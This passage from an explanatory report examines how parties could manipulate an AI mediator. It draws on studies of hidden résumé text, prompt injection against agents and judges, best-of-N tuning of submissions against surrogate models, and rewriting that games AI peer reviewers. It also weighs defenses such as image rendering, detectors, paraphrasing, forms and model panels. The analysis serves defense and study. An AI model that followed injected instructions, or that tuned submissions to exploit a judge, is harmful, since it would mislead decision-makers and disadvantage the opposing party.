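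The gap between 8.5% and 98% probably comes mostly from differences in the actions the hidden text is meant to trigger. Developers train agents against plainly harmful actions, such as deleting data because of an instruction in an email, whereas praising a paper is something reviewers often do. An AI mediator is closer to the reviewer, because $6,100 is as ordinary a proposal as $4,700 and nothing about it looks like an attack. The agent results are therefore a poor guide to how well a mediator would resist hidden instructions.

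Recent results for agents are also mixed. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so the low figure isn't evidence of resistance. Injected text also made models worse at their assigned tasks. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on these fell from 77.5% to 62.6%, which suggests that a hidden command could spoil a mediator's summary even if the attack fails.

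In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026), Watson, Bücheler and Richards studied a task closer to what a mediator does with a file. They had five models turn source documents into inspection reports, customs forms and similar records, and ran 3,000 trials with injected text. Commands to override the task never worked on Claude Sonnet (the paper gives the version as both 4.6 and 5) and worked 30% of the time on GPT-4o. Most attacks of every kind worked on the other three, all small open models.

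Vulnerability to plain commands seems to be falling, at least in the leading companies' models. In 2025 a plain command swayed Claude 3 Opus as a judge in about 30% of trials, and in 2026 an override command never worked on Claude Sonnet. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, and the Turin results are evidence against a decline. Developers evidently don't regard the problem as solved. The competition was still holding rounds in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also helping to pay for a separate contest with large prizes for successful injections.

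### Favorable text without a command

Watson and colleagues also tried injections that told the model a piece of information was wrong and supplied a false replacement. Claude Sonnet, which had resisted every override command, accepted 45% of these false corrections, and GPT-4o accepted all of them. Watson and colleagues suggest that a correction looks like normal use, because people do tell models that a date or a quantity needs changing.

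In about half the trials, the injected text was at the end of the user's own request, where a party to a dispute couldn't put it. Across all models and attack types, text inside the source document worked in 57% of trials, compared with 73% for text in the request, but false corrections were the most successful type in both places. Unlike these models, a mediator also has the other party's account of the facts, but this protects it only if that account covers the same point.

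The other kind of hidden content is extra evidence rather than a command to the model, such as an added qualification in a résumé or the inspector's opinion in the roofer's statement. A filter that looks for commands won't catch it, because the wording is normal and the only suspicious thing is that people can't see it.

Most résumés with deliberately hidden text contain no hidden instructions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector first looked for text that a reader would miss because of its size, color or faintness, then used a language model to judge whether it was hidden on purpose. It flagged 993 of 83,277 résumés in one dataset (1.19%) and 1,037 of 113,405 in the other (0.91%). Of the flagged résumés, 90.5% in the first dataset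 and 95.7% in the second contained no instruction. Most of these hid lists of skills, and others hid invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Two general-purpose detectors that look for commands caught only 5% and 7% of a sample of such résumés.

Zhang and colleagues' 1% figure may be too high or too low, though they call it a conservative lower bound. When they checked flagged résumés by hand, they estimated that about 14% were false alarms, which would lower the rate to roughly 0.9%. They also checked 100 résumés that their detectors had passed and found nothing hidden. But a sample of 100 can't rule out that 2% or 3% of the passed résumés had something hidden in them, which would be more cases than the detectors found.

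In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the share of résumés flagged was between 0.6% and 0.8% through 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Applicants were hiding keywords to fool ordinary search software before employers used language models, so calling all of this prompt injection makes the practice sound newer than it is. Explicit instructions appeared in 9.5% of flagged résumés in the more recent dataset, compared with 4.3% in the one starting in 2019, so that part of the practice may be growing.

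The 1% rate for job applications may not apply to mediation. A job applicant competes with many others and may never hear why an application failed, while the roofer faces one opponent with good reason to study the file. But hiding a sentence takes no special skill, and the opponent's scrutiny can't deter it when the other side never sees the submission, as in a private intake chat.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden text got anyone hired. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but stopped helping once many did. If the same holds for disputes, hidden facts would do the most damage in close cases where only one party uses them.

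## What a party gains by optimizing its submission with its own AI

The roofer can also influence the mediator without hidden text, by filing whichever of many drafts scores best. In experiments on AI peer review, similar rewriting raised papers' average scores by between almost nothing and 1.2 points out of 10, although it was meant to leave their methods and results unchanged. None of these experiments used a dispute, so they don't show how much a party could gain from a mediator.

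### How the loop works

An optimization attack is repeated rewriting of a submission, guided by a model's scores, to raise the chance of a favorable result. For the roofer, it could go like this:

1. The roofer gives an AI the contract, the photographs and an account of the job, and the AI drafts a statement.
2. A second model plays the mediator. It reads the draft, along with a guess at what the homeowner will say, and proposes a payment.
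3. The AI writes several new versions, and the second model proposes a payment for each.
4. The roofer keeps the version with the highest payment and repeats step 3 until the figure stops rising.

The second model is a surrogate, which a party can query freely and uses in place of the mediator's model. The attack therefore depends partly on how well a statement tuned on the surrogate works on the mediator's model.

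To save time, a roofer can ask the AI for a hundred separate drafts instead of revising one, then file the draft that scores highest. With more time, the roofer can give the AI the surrogate's explanation as well as its figure. The AI can then use the next draft to fix any problem identified in the explanation, such as the roofer's failure to account for the wet brickwork. Any good chatbot can do both.

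Searching with a model's internals takes more skill and requires a model the party can download. Software calculates how each possible word change would affect the probability of the desired answer, tries the most promising changes and repeats. This often produces a string of words that no person would write.

### What picking the best draft is worth

Suppose the party's AI writes many equally sound drafts, and a model's scores for them vary at random, following a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts should then be about 1.8*s* above the average, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 2.5*s* above it. Since the drafts are equally sound, the party gains only because it chooses one after seeing the scores.

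If wording alone made the mediator's proposals in the roofing dispute vary with a standard deviation of $300, the roofer would gain about $530 by submitting the best of 16 drafts and about $750 by submitting the best of 100. Another 100 drafts would add only about $70.

The roofer would get all of this only by rehearsing on the mediator's own model and measuring each draft exactly. Because answers vary from run to run, a top score is partly luck, and the luck won't carry over when the mediator reads the statement. A surrogate may also favor different wording. If the scores follow bell curves, both problems reduce the gain in the same way:

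*expected gain = c × s × r*

Here *c* is 1.8 for 16 drafts or 2.5 for 100, *s* is the spread in the mediator's average response to the different drafts, and *r* is the correlation between that response and the scores the roofer used to choose. Suppose the roofer tests drafts on the mediator's own model but scores each only once, and the run-to-run variation is also $300. Then *r* is about 0.7, and choosing the best of 16 drafts gains the roofer about $375 instead of $530. Averaging six scores for each draft raises the gain to about $490. If the roofer instead uses a surrogate that agrees only loosely with the mediator, with an *r* of 0.3, the gain falls to about $160.

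The spread *s* could also be small, since drafts that one AI writes from the same facts tend to be similar, and wording may have little effect when the contract is clear. But revising in rounds can produce a larger gain than this calculation gives, because each round starts from the best draft of the previous one.

### Strings that a reader would notice

In two early attacks on model judges, both from 2024, researchers looked for effective strings of text instead of better drafts. Vyas Raina, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales used the output probabilities of a model they controlled to build universal phrases, meant to raise the score of any text that contained them. Jiawen Shi and colleagues created JudgeDeceiver, which optimizes an inserted passage so that the judge selects what Al Masoud and colleagues call "an attacker-chosen response".

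Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested the universal-phrase method, a fixed template adapted from JudgeDeceiver, and 13 other attacks. They started with deliberately poor answers and measured how much each attack raised the judge's score, subtracting any real change in quality. In the translation tests, attacks that searched through vocabulary or used a model's internals did badly against other models, and their average effect after adjusting for quality was negative for all four judges.

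A fixed template that combined several prompt-injection tricks did much better without any search. It raised the adjusted score in about 95% of trials, and in 51% of direct comparisons the judge failed to choose the better translation. The most effective search-based attacks worked on the whole answer and needed only the judge's feedback. The searches had limited budgets, so longer ones might do better.

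Li, Xu and colleagues also attacked a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud, using one flawed answer. Rewriting the answer with guidance from the service's scores produced no stable gain. When they added repetitive, irrelevant text to the end of the answer, the overall score reached about 8 out of 10 at a total length of 2,000 characters. But in the service's "Plus" version, the score fell to about 1 at some shorter lengths. An attacker who couldn't see the scores could not have known which length to use.

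A person reading the roofer's statement would notice a string of random words or a page of filler, but not fluent rewriting.

### Rewording that reads like good drafting

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of rewording in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*. They changed only the paper's abstract, which made up about 3.5% of the text. In each of five rounds, an AI usually wrote four new abstracts, and a reviewing model rated the paper six times with each one. If the best new abstract beat the current one, it became the starting point for the next round. Tuning a ten-page paper took about five minutes and cost $1.

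One experiment tested three rewriting instructions on 80 rejected conference papers: keep the meaning exactly, write a fresh abstract from a summary of the paper, or exaggerate its claims. Writing a fresh abstract worked best. For about 38% of papers, at least one of the three methods raised the rating by a statistically significant amount. With three tries at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce such a result for at most about 15% of papers, so most of these gains are probably real. The papers that improved significantly gained an average of 1.31 points out of 10 when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and 0.88 when GPT-5.4 Mini was. If the other papers gained nothing, the average gains across all papers would be only about 0.5 and 0.3 points.

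Clearer prose doesn't seem to explain the result. The reviewers' ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation, and the new abstracts were slightly less fluent than the originals by a standard measure.

The effect was weaker on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, where the abstract was only about 1.5% of the text. The success rate was 20% with Gemini and 5% with GPT, and 5% is no better than chance. A roofer's statement would be a much larger part of a small mediation file, so the weaker effect seen in long papers may not protect the homeowner much.

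In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave an AI the full text of a paper and one AI review of it, then asked for a single rewrite, which cost about 25 cents. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. But some of the rewrites added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, and part of the gain may have come from these additions.

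*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest average gain. Its system could rewrite a paper's introduction, discussion and other framing, and rephrase its account of methods and results, but could not change the data, figures, equations or proofs. In each of up to eight rounds, the system read three AI reviews, chose how to respond, edited the paper and kept the new version only if the reviews improved. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 across three reviewing models, and 75.1% of papers gained at least a full point. Luck explains little of this gain, because repeated reviews of the same paper differed by a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 points, so picking the highest-scoring of eight equally good versions would add about 0.2 at most.

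In a test by Yang and colleagues, ordinary editing by an AI produced more than half as much gain as the attack. They had a second AI revise papers for the same number of rounds, without trying to game the reviewer. On a subset of papers, this gained 0.90 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, compared with 1.53 for the attack, and 0.55 compared with 1.02 with Sonnet 4.5. None of these experiments used a skilled human editor for comparison.

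The most effective edits changed how the reviewer understood the work. The system kept the new version in 49% of rounds that repositioned a paper relative to earlier research, but in only 28% of rounds that polished sentences. Emphasizing strengths was also more reliable than explaining away weaknesses. Reviews became more positive about a paper's strengths in 86% of rounds, but harsher about its weaknesses in 32%.

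One paper's score rose from 3 to 6 out of 10 with the same two datasets. The reviewer first complained that there were only two. After the rewrite described them as "complementary data regimes", the reviewer listed that phrase among the paper's strengths, though a milder form of the complaint remained. The rewrite also added some minor limitations, and the reviewer criticized those while dropping some of the earlier objections. The roofer could do much the same by presenting the only two photographs of the flashing as the two most informative views, and by apologizing for finishing a day late.

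But it isn't clear that the content always stayed the same. Three people compared 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original, and judged the scientific content preserved in only 20 pairs. The main claims had changed the most, averaging 0.97 on a scale where 2 means unchanged. Yang and colleagues attribute this to framing, but stronger claims make it a somewhat different paper. In a dispute, a stronger claim about what caused the leak would clearly change the substance.

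### Why the gains vary so much

A larger experiment found much smaller gains. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 4,080 rewrites of 120 papers on five reviewing models. Most rewrites changed one of six features of the writing in one direction, for example by making the claims bolder or more cautious. Others pushed all six in the favorable direction at once. These combined rewrites gained an average of 0.38 points out of 10 when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them, but only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did.

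| Experiment | What the AI could rewrite | Kept only versions that scored better? | Average gain out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Whole paper, once | No | 0.45 |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Abstract only | Yes | 0.88 to 1.31, among the 38% of papers that succeeded |
| Yang and colleagues | Framing and explanation | Yes | 1.21 |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Whole paper, with instructions to preserve content | No | 0.03 to 0.38 |

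Selection probably accounts for much of the difference. Yang and colleagues' system kept new versions in only about 31% of rounds, while Li, Wang and colleagues kept every usable rewrite, good or bad. GPT-5 mini was a reviewer in both experiments. The scores it gave rose by 0.91 points under Yang and colleagues' selective loop. In the other experiment, under the standard review instructions, a single combined rewrite raised them by only 0.12 or 0.47 points, depending on the rewriter. The papers and prompts also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

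Feedback without selection didn't help. Li, Wang and colleagues had the rewriting model review its first version and revise it accordingly. On average, the result was slightly worse than a second rewrite with no review. Rounds after the second added little. For the roofer, a chatbot's advice about how a mediator might react would therefore be less useful than a score for choosing between versions, and the best source of scores would be a model that reacts as the mediator does.

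The gain also depends on the starting score. In the same experiment, papers that a model first rated between 1 and 3 gained an average of 1.42 points from a combined rewrite, while those it rated between 8 and 10 lost 0.88. Most manuscripts received only one review, so part of this difference is regression to the mean. But Li, Zhang and colleagues, who used eight reviews before and eight after, also found that low-rated papers gained more. Their success rate was over 50% for papers that the AI had clearly rejected and below 30% for borderline ones. If disputes work the same way, tuning would help most when a party's first draft had done badly, whether because of a weak case or a weak draft. The gains seem to have a limit, though, since Yang and colleagues found that papers with concrete gaps in their experiments stopped improving at around 5.0 to 5.5 points.

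In Li, Wang and colleagues' tests, more cautious claims lowered scores by an average of 0.35 points, and bolder ones raised them by 0.19. Putting more emphasis on favorable comparisons in the evidence raised scores by 0.29, and putting less emphasis on them lowered scores by 0.30. Fancier or simpler vocabulary made almost no difference. A homeowner who honestly writes that the flashing "may" have caused the leak could be at a disadvantage against a roofer who confidently blames the brickwork.

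Telling the model to ignore presentation is not enough to fix this. Li, Wang and colleagues also tested a stricter prompt that demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by an average of 1.36 points, but the models were about as sensitive to rhetoric as before.

### Is fluent tuning manipulation?

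There is a good argument that tuning a submission with AI isn't manipulation, since people pay lawyers for much the same thing. Yang and colleagues accept that clearer writing can fairly earn a better review, and say that their edits are normal academic practice and break no conference rule. Tuning may also help a homeowner who has a good case but writes badly, and at about a dollar, most people could afford it.

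The counterargument is that the winning draft wins for the wrong reasons. In response to the claim that rewriting improves papers, Baumann and colleagues point out that the rewrites change only the text, add no new experiments, and serve the AI reviewer's preferences. In the experiment on abstracts, the reviewing models rated the research as sounder even though it hadn't changed. A mediator that made the same mistake would credit the roofer with evidence that doesn't exist. Money may also still matter. On one paper that had resisted the usual attack, Li, Zhang and colleagues spent about 17 times as much and gained roughly another point.

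Yang and colleagues conclude that no one can tell from the text alone whether an edit clarifies or misleads, because the same edit can do either, depending on whether it fits the underlying science. Judging edits by whether they fit the facts suits disputes better than limiting the number of drafts would. The roofer's statement that the flashing met the manufacturer's specification is fair if it's true, even on the two-hundredth draft, and unfair if the roofer never checked.

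Choosing among accurate drafts purely by score remains a hard case. It seems closer to exploiting a flaw in the mediator than to deceiving the homeowner, so the operator probably has more responsibility to fix the flaw than the roofer has to avoid using it. The choice still produces a manipulation effect that harms the homeowner.

### What would be different in a dispute

Unlike the AI reviewers, a mediator usually has an opposing account to compare with the roofer's, which may make manipulation harder. Li, Xu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often when a judge compared two answers than when it scored one. In a small test with one judge model, success generally fell further as they added more answers. But those judges had a good answer for comparison, while a homeowner's statement may be vague or badly written. The homeowner may also have optimized the statement with AI, and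 whether two AI advocates cancel each other out is a separate question.

Unlike a reviewer reading a finished paper, a mediator can also ask questions. If it asks the roofer, "Who sealed the joint beside the chimney?", the roofer may not have rehearsed an answer. But the roofer could run each answer through the same loop.

The easiest useful experiment would be to measure *s*. Researchers could write fifty accurate statements for one side of a real dispute, keep the rest of the file fixed, and have a mediator propose a payment several times for each. If the average proposals differed by only $20 from one statement to another, picking the best draft would hardly be worth the roofer's time, but a $500 difference would give even a party that would never forge a document a strong reason to pick the best draft.

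## Filtering and restructuring submissions before a model weighs them

An operator can keep most hidden text away from an AI mediator and make visible commands less likely to work. Slanted or false statements are much harder to filter, because the mediator needs each party's claims and software that removes slant often removes facts too.

Sanitizing means removing or rewriting parts of a submission before the deciding model sees it. *PISanitizer* (2025) sets three goals for sanitizing: block the attack, run efficiently, and leave the model able to do its task. The third goal is the hardest to meet in a dispute.

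### Reading only what a person would see

Giving the mediator only an image of each page, or the text that character-recognition software extracts from that image, filters out the roofer's line about an inspector in white text. Anything a person can see still gets through, including false claims.

Converting text to an image also weakens any commands visible in it. Developers mostly train models to follow instructions in text, and to describe or answer questions about images. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, used this difference as a defense by turning untrusted text into images. They then attacked the defense with two automated methods and seven paid experts, who spent 144 hours on it. Each figure below is the share of test cases in which at least one of their attacks succeeded.

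| Model | Document as text | Document as image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The gain was large for three models and small for the others, two of which already resisted most attacks. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues rendered the text itself as an image, which would make any hidden line visible to the model. An operator who receives PDFs should render the original page instead.

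*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that all six models tested were less likely to follow a command to add a line to an answer or change its format when the command came in an image instead of text. But one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, still replaced its entire answer with the attacker's phrase in 78% of image trials, compared with 99% for text. Larger type and sharper images each raised that model's compliance rate by more than 25 percentage points. A party controls the type size if the operator makes the images from the party's own pages.

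Models can also perform worse when they read text from images. On questions that required combining two separate passages, Qwen's score fell from 59 to 37 and GPT-5-nano's from 87 to 77, while the other four models' scores changed by less than three points. A mediator often has to combine passages, for example when it checks a date in the contract against a text message. Tasks that depend on exact characters can also suffer. In tests by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, two of three models scored 9 or 10 points lower at editing code, where one misread character can spoil the result. In a dispute, a mediator could misread a digit in an invoice.

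### Scanning for hidden text and commands

Discarding hidden text protects the mediator, but then nobody learns of the attempt. To detect it, an operator can compare the text extracted from a page with the text visible on it. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that first searches for passages resembling any of ten suspicious phrases, such as a request for a positive review. The tool then renders that part of the page as an image, reads the image with character-recognition software and checks whether any of the extracted words are missing from it.

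The tool found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one. That result overstates how well it works, because Murray had found many of these documents by searching the web for similar phrases. Among 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false. The organizers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the authors had removed them from the final versions or the tool missed them. It would also miss the sentence about the roofer's inspector, which resembles none of the ten phrases. An operator could run the comparison on every passage instead, but that would take longer and raise more false alarms from small print and unusual characters.

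Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained a detector on both the words and the drawing instructions in PDFs. It missed 2 of 973 files with hidden commands, while PromptGuard, a Meta detector that received only the extracted text, caught about a quarter of them. The new detector also wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. The reported totals imply that all 78 were among the 973 harmless files built to closely resemble the injected ones, a false-alarm rate of 8% for that group. Disputes may produce many such lookalikes, because scanned contracts often carry an invisible layer of text that makes them searchable. All the test files were synthetic single pages, and the detector ranked files worse than chance when they used one hiding method absent from its training data.

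Other detectors examine only the words, looking for hidden or visible commands. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) had one model argue that a text was an attack, another argue that it was harmless, and a third decide. They compared this with a single model judging the text directly. The attacks came from a public contest in hijacking an email assistant, and the harmless texts contained words typical of attacks.

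| Underlying model | Attacks caught, single model | Attacks caught, CourtGuard | Harmless texts passed, single model | Harmless texts passed, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 58.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 90.6% | 94.6% |
| Phi-4 mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

On average, CourtGuard passed about 6 percentage points more of the harmless texts than the single model but caught about 20 points fewer of the attacks. Wu and Maslowski suggest that the single model tends to assume its verdict from the start, whereas CourtGuard's judge has to consider an innocent explanation. False alarms matter in a dispute between a roofer and a homeowner because their ordinary messages contain phrases like "ignore my last text". The operator can use the more suspicious detector if a person reviews everything it flags, but if the software deletes flagged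 text automatically, a false alarm could remove the homeowner's best evidence.

### Marking party text as data

An operator can also leave the submission unchanged and tell the model how to treat it. One of the defenses in *INFUSE* puts labels around each piece of outside material and adds a reminder not to follow instructions from untrusted data. Another common method repeats the mediator's task after the party's text. Both require almost no extra work and stop crude commands.

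They do much less against someone who designs an attack to get around them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on AI agents. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks found by an automated search against the defended system succeeded more than 95% of the time. *PARSE* (2026) points out that labels also give the model no signal when planted text mimics the document around it. The false line about the inspector would have the same label as the rest of the roofer's statement. Apart from any protection against commands, labels help a mediator attribute claims. Because they mark which words are the roofer's, the mediator can write "the roofer says an inspector blamed the brickwork" instead of stating it as fact.

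Li, Xu and colleagues tested eight defenses for model judges, including labels, reminders and detectors. No defense was best on all three measures of robustness, usefulness and efficiency. Breaking the text into different word fragments, which disrupts carefully tuned strings, stopped the most attacks but made the judge substantially worse at its ordinary work. Asking a model whether each answer contained an attack gave a better balance and required one extra call per answer.

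Instructions to resist persuasion have a limited effect too. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that model judges gave higher scores to solutions to math problems when they contained persuasive language. The increase was as much as 4.2% even for GPT-4o, the most robust judge tested. Some prompts reduced the effect, but most of it remained. Persuasion may have more influence on a mediator weighing two accounts of a leak, because it has no right answer to check them against, as a judge of math solutions does.

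### Paraphrasing by a separate model

If the wording itself may be the weapon, the operator can have a second model rewrite the submission and show the mediator only the new version. The instruction can be very short. The one in *INFUSE* asks for "neutral, factual information only". Suppose the roofer's statement contains this passage:

> In twenty-two years nobody has ever questioned my work, and I am absolutely certain the flashing is not the problem. The mortar above it was rotten. My screwdriver went in up to the handle, and I called the homeowner up the ladder to see it. They told me to leave it until spring. Now I can't make payroll.

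The second model might return this:

> The roofer has 22 years of experience and attributes the leak to deteriorated mortar above the flashing. The roofer told the homeowner about the mortar's condition. The unpaid bill has affected the roofer's finances.

The paraphrase removes the boast, the certainty, and most of the benefit of testing two hundred drafts to find the wording that works best on a model. But it also drops the screwdriver, which showed how bad the mortar was, and the homeowner's reply. That reply may be the most important fact in the passage, because it suggests that the homeowner knew about the problem and chose to wait. The paraphrase also presents the roofer's claim that the homeowner knew as fact, which makes a lie more credible if the conversation on the ladder never happened.

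The best measurement of this trade-off comes from Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, who compared their image defense with DataFilter, a model that rewrites documents to remove injected commands. Without a defense, at least one of three attacks worked in 71% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. DataFilter cut this to between 12.5% and 32.1%, but the share of trials in which the model correctly answered all three questions about the document also fell, from 96–99% to 87–88%. These were simple comprehension questions, and a dispute may depend on a much smaller detail.

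*PARSE* describes paraphrasing as indiscriminate because it rewrites legitimate language of authority along with the injected kind. A contract clause saying that the roofer "must" replace defective flashing, for example, should keep its exact wording. The operator should therefore paraphrase only the statements that parties write for the mediation, not contracts or messages.

The rewriting model reads the raw submission, so a party can attack it too, as *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes. The model may also add a bias of its own. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, warns that the models' tendency toward a positive tone could turn an argument against something into an argument for it. A homeowner's blunt complaint might become a mild concern.

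Some sanitizers delete sentences instead of rewriting them. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses a model to classify each sentence as supporting, contradicting or being unrelated to the task. This works well against commands to do something unrelated to the task. But sentences about the invented inspector are on topic, so a relevance test would be unlikely to remove them.

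### Fixed fields and claims linked to evidence

The operator can go further and replace the free statement with a form. The same passage might become:

| Question | Roofer's answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the leak? | Decayed mortar above the flashing | Photograph 4 |
| Did you warn the homeowner? | Yes | None |
| What payment do you want? | $9,400 | Final bill |

The form removes almost all the tone, order and repetition. It also shows that only the roofer's word supports the warning, and it lets the homeowner answer the same questions. But it has no place for "leave it until spring", and the word "None" makes a conversation that really happened look doubtful, although people on small jobs agree on many things verbally. An extra box for anything else would keep the detail but also let the slanted prose back in. The roofer can also give a false answer.

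Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, developed a more elaborate structure called LexGuard and tested it on Chinese criminal cases. It works in four steps:

1. Before any case arrives, a language model translates the statutes into logical conditions, which the system checks for errors.
2. Two models, one taking the prosecution's side and one the defense's, list the facts of the case. They tag each fact with a legal element, such as intent or harm, and link it to the passage that supports it.
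3. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, determines which statutes fit the facts. A fact that no condition mentions has no effect.
4. If the two sides' facts conflict, the solver identifies the conflict and the models go back to the text.

Chen, Cai and colleagues then added material that should not have changed the result, including emotional language, irrelevant expert opinions and commands to reach a particular verdict. These attacks succeeded 49.9% of the time against LexGuard and 56.3% against GPT-5.2, the model it is built on. Of the answers that were right before the attack, LexGuard kept about 16% and GPT-5.2 alone kept less than 1%, so LexGuard is an improvement but still far from safe.

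Flattery can't sway the solver itself, but it can sway the models that supply its input, and Chen, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that those models' errors carry through to the result. Linking a fact to a passage proves only that somebody wrote it. The method also covers only statutes and handles deliberately vague rules poorly, while a roofing dispute may depend on a vague standard such as whether the work was done with reasonable skill. The method is cheap and fast, at about eight cents and under two minutes a case.

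On the opposite test, which measures whether a system changes its answer appropriately when a legally important fact changes, LexGuard scored 0.84 and GPT-5.2 alone scored 0.74. Operators should run this kind of test on any sanitizer, because one that made the mediator ignore everything would otherwise look perfectly resistant to manipulation.

### Polling several models

Instead of cleaning the submission, the operator can have several models read it and follow the majority. Maloyan measured this for the model judge Gemma 3 4B, which was fooled 73.8% of the time by wording found through an automated search.

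| Defense | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Filter for content that breaks usage rules | 67.5% |
| Filter for commands | 63.7% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 58.4% |
| All three filters | 42.1% |
| Panel of three different models | 39.4% |
| Panel of five | 26.8% |
| Panel of seven | 19.3% |

The baseline for the comparison is the most vulnerable model in the study. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are also old by now, had rates of 45.7% and 42.9% on their own, so part of the panels' advantage could come from consulting better models.

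A panel of models helps only if most of its members usually resist an attack and they fail on different cases. If an attack fools each of seven models 30% of the time, independently of one another, it will fool a majority only about 13% of the time. If it fools each of them 70% of the time, it will fool a majority about 87% of the time, so the panel does worse than a single model. If all seven fail on the same cases, the panel does no better than a single model. In Maloyan's preliminary tests, panels drawn from one family of models helped much less than mixed ones.

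Because a mediator proposes a sum, the operator would take the median of the seven models' proposals instead of a vote. One model that follows a hidden command can't move the median far. But if confident wording adds $300 to every model's proposal, it adds $300 to the median too. Disagreement between the models may be more useful as a warning sign. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that such disagreement is among the signals an attacker can't easily control. If six models propose about $4,700 and one proposes $9,000, a person should read the file.

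### When parties adapt to the defense

Most published defenses do well against a fixed list of known attacks but much worse against attackers who study the defense. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 participants, and got past most of them over 90% of the time. The papers that introduced these defenses had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

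*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports similar but less extreme results. With one small model, the best fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of keeping a model from revealing secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked each answer before anyone saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can only partly protect a mediator. It can reject a proposal that exceeds the bill or cites an exhibit that doesn't exist, but a $6,100 proposal contains nothing like a leaked secret for the software to detect.

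The roofer gets fewer tries with the live mediator than these attackers had, but can practice on their own copy of the filter if it is public. If the roofer knows that a paraphraser will strip out adjectives, it is even easier to put the slant into the facts. A neutral rewrite would leave "The homeowner refused a chimney repair" largely intact, whether or not that fairly describes the homeowner saying "leave it until spring".

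### What the parties lose

A filter that reduces every submission to bare facts also removes the arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a legal decision-maker should stay open to compelling arguments. The roofer may have a good reason why a warning about mortar should shift responsibility for the leak, and a filter that keeps only facts would remove it.

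Rewriting could help people who write poorly, since it puts both statements into the same clear prose and removes the advantage of a party who writes better or has a better AI. It could also hurt them, because the rewriting model has to guess what unclear sentences mean. Suppose a homeowner who is still learning English writes, "They did not fix the metal before the rain." This could mean that the roofer never fastened the flashing or that the roofer failed to come back and repair it. The model will probably pick one meaning and state it fluently, so the mediator can't tell that the original was ambiguous. A homeowner with weak English is also less likely to notice if the model chose the wrong meaning. The experiments above measured blocked attacks and correct answers, but not whether errors fall more often on people who write poorly, so it is unknown whether rewriting helps them more than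 it hurts them.

Parties may also care whether the mediator has heard them. A homeowner who described three nights of emptying buckets may not recognize their account in "the homeowner reports water entry", and a party who feels ignored may reject a fair proposal. The operator can reduce this problem by keeping the original submission for the human neutral and using two models. One reads the original and talks to the homeowner, while the other sees only the cleaned version and proposes the sum. The first model could then acknowledge the nights of emptying buckets without that detail affecting the sum, unless it is relevant to the damage.

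### Letting the parties check the summaries

The easiest remedy for a bad rewrite is to show it to the person who wrote the original. The American Arbitration Association already has each party confirm or correct the AI's summary of its claims and evidence. In the roofing case, the roofer would probably notice that "leave it until spring" was missing and ask for it to be restored. A filter can't do this as well, because only the parties know which small detail matters.

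But parties have reason to correct only the errors that hurt them. If the summary of the roofer's account leaves out an admission that the flashing was a little short, the roofer will readily confirm the summary. The homeowner could object only if they saw both the summary and the original, which private intake prevents. A party may also approve a fluent summary without checking it closely.

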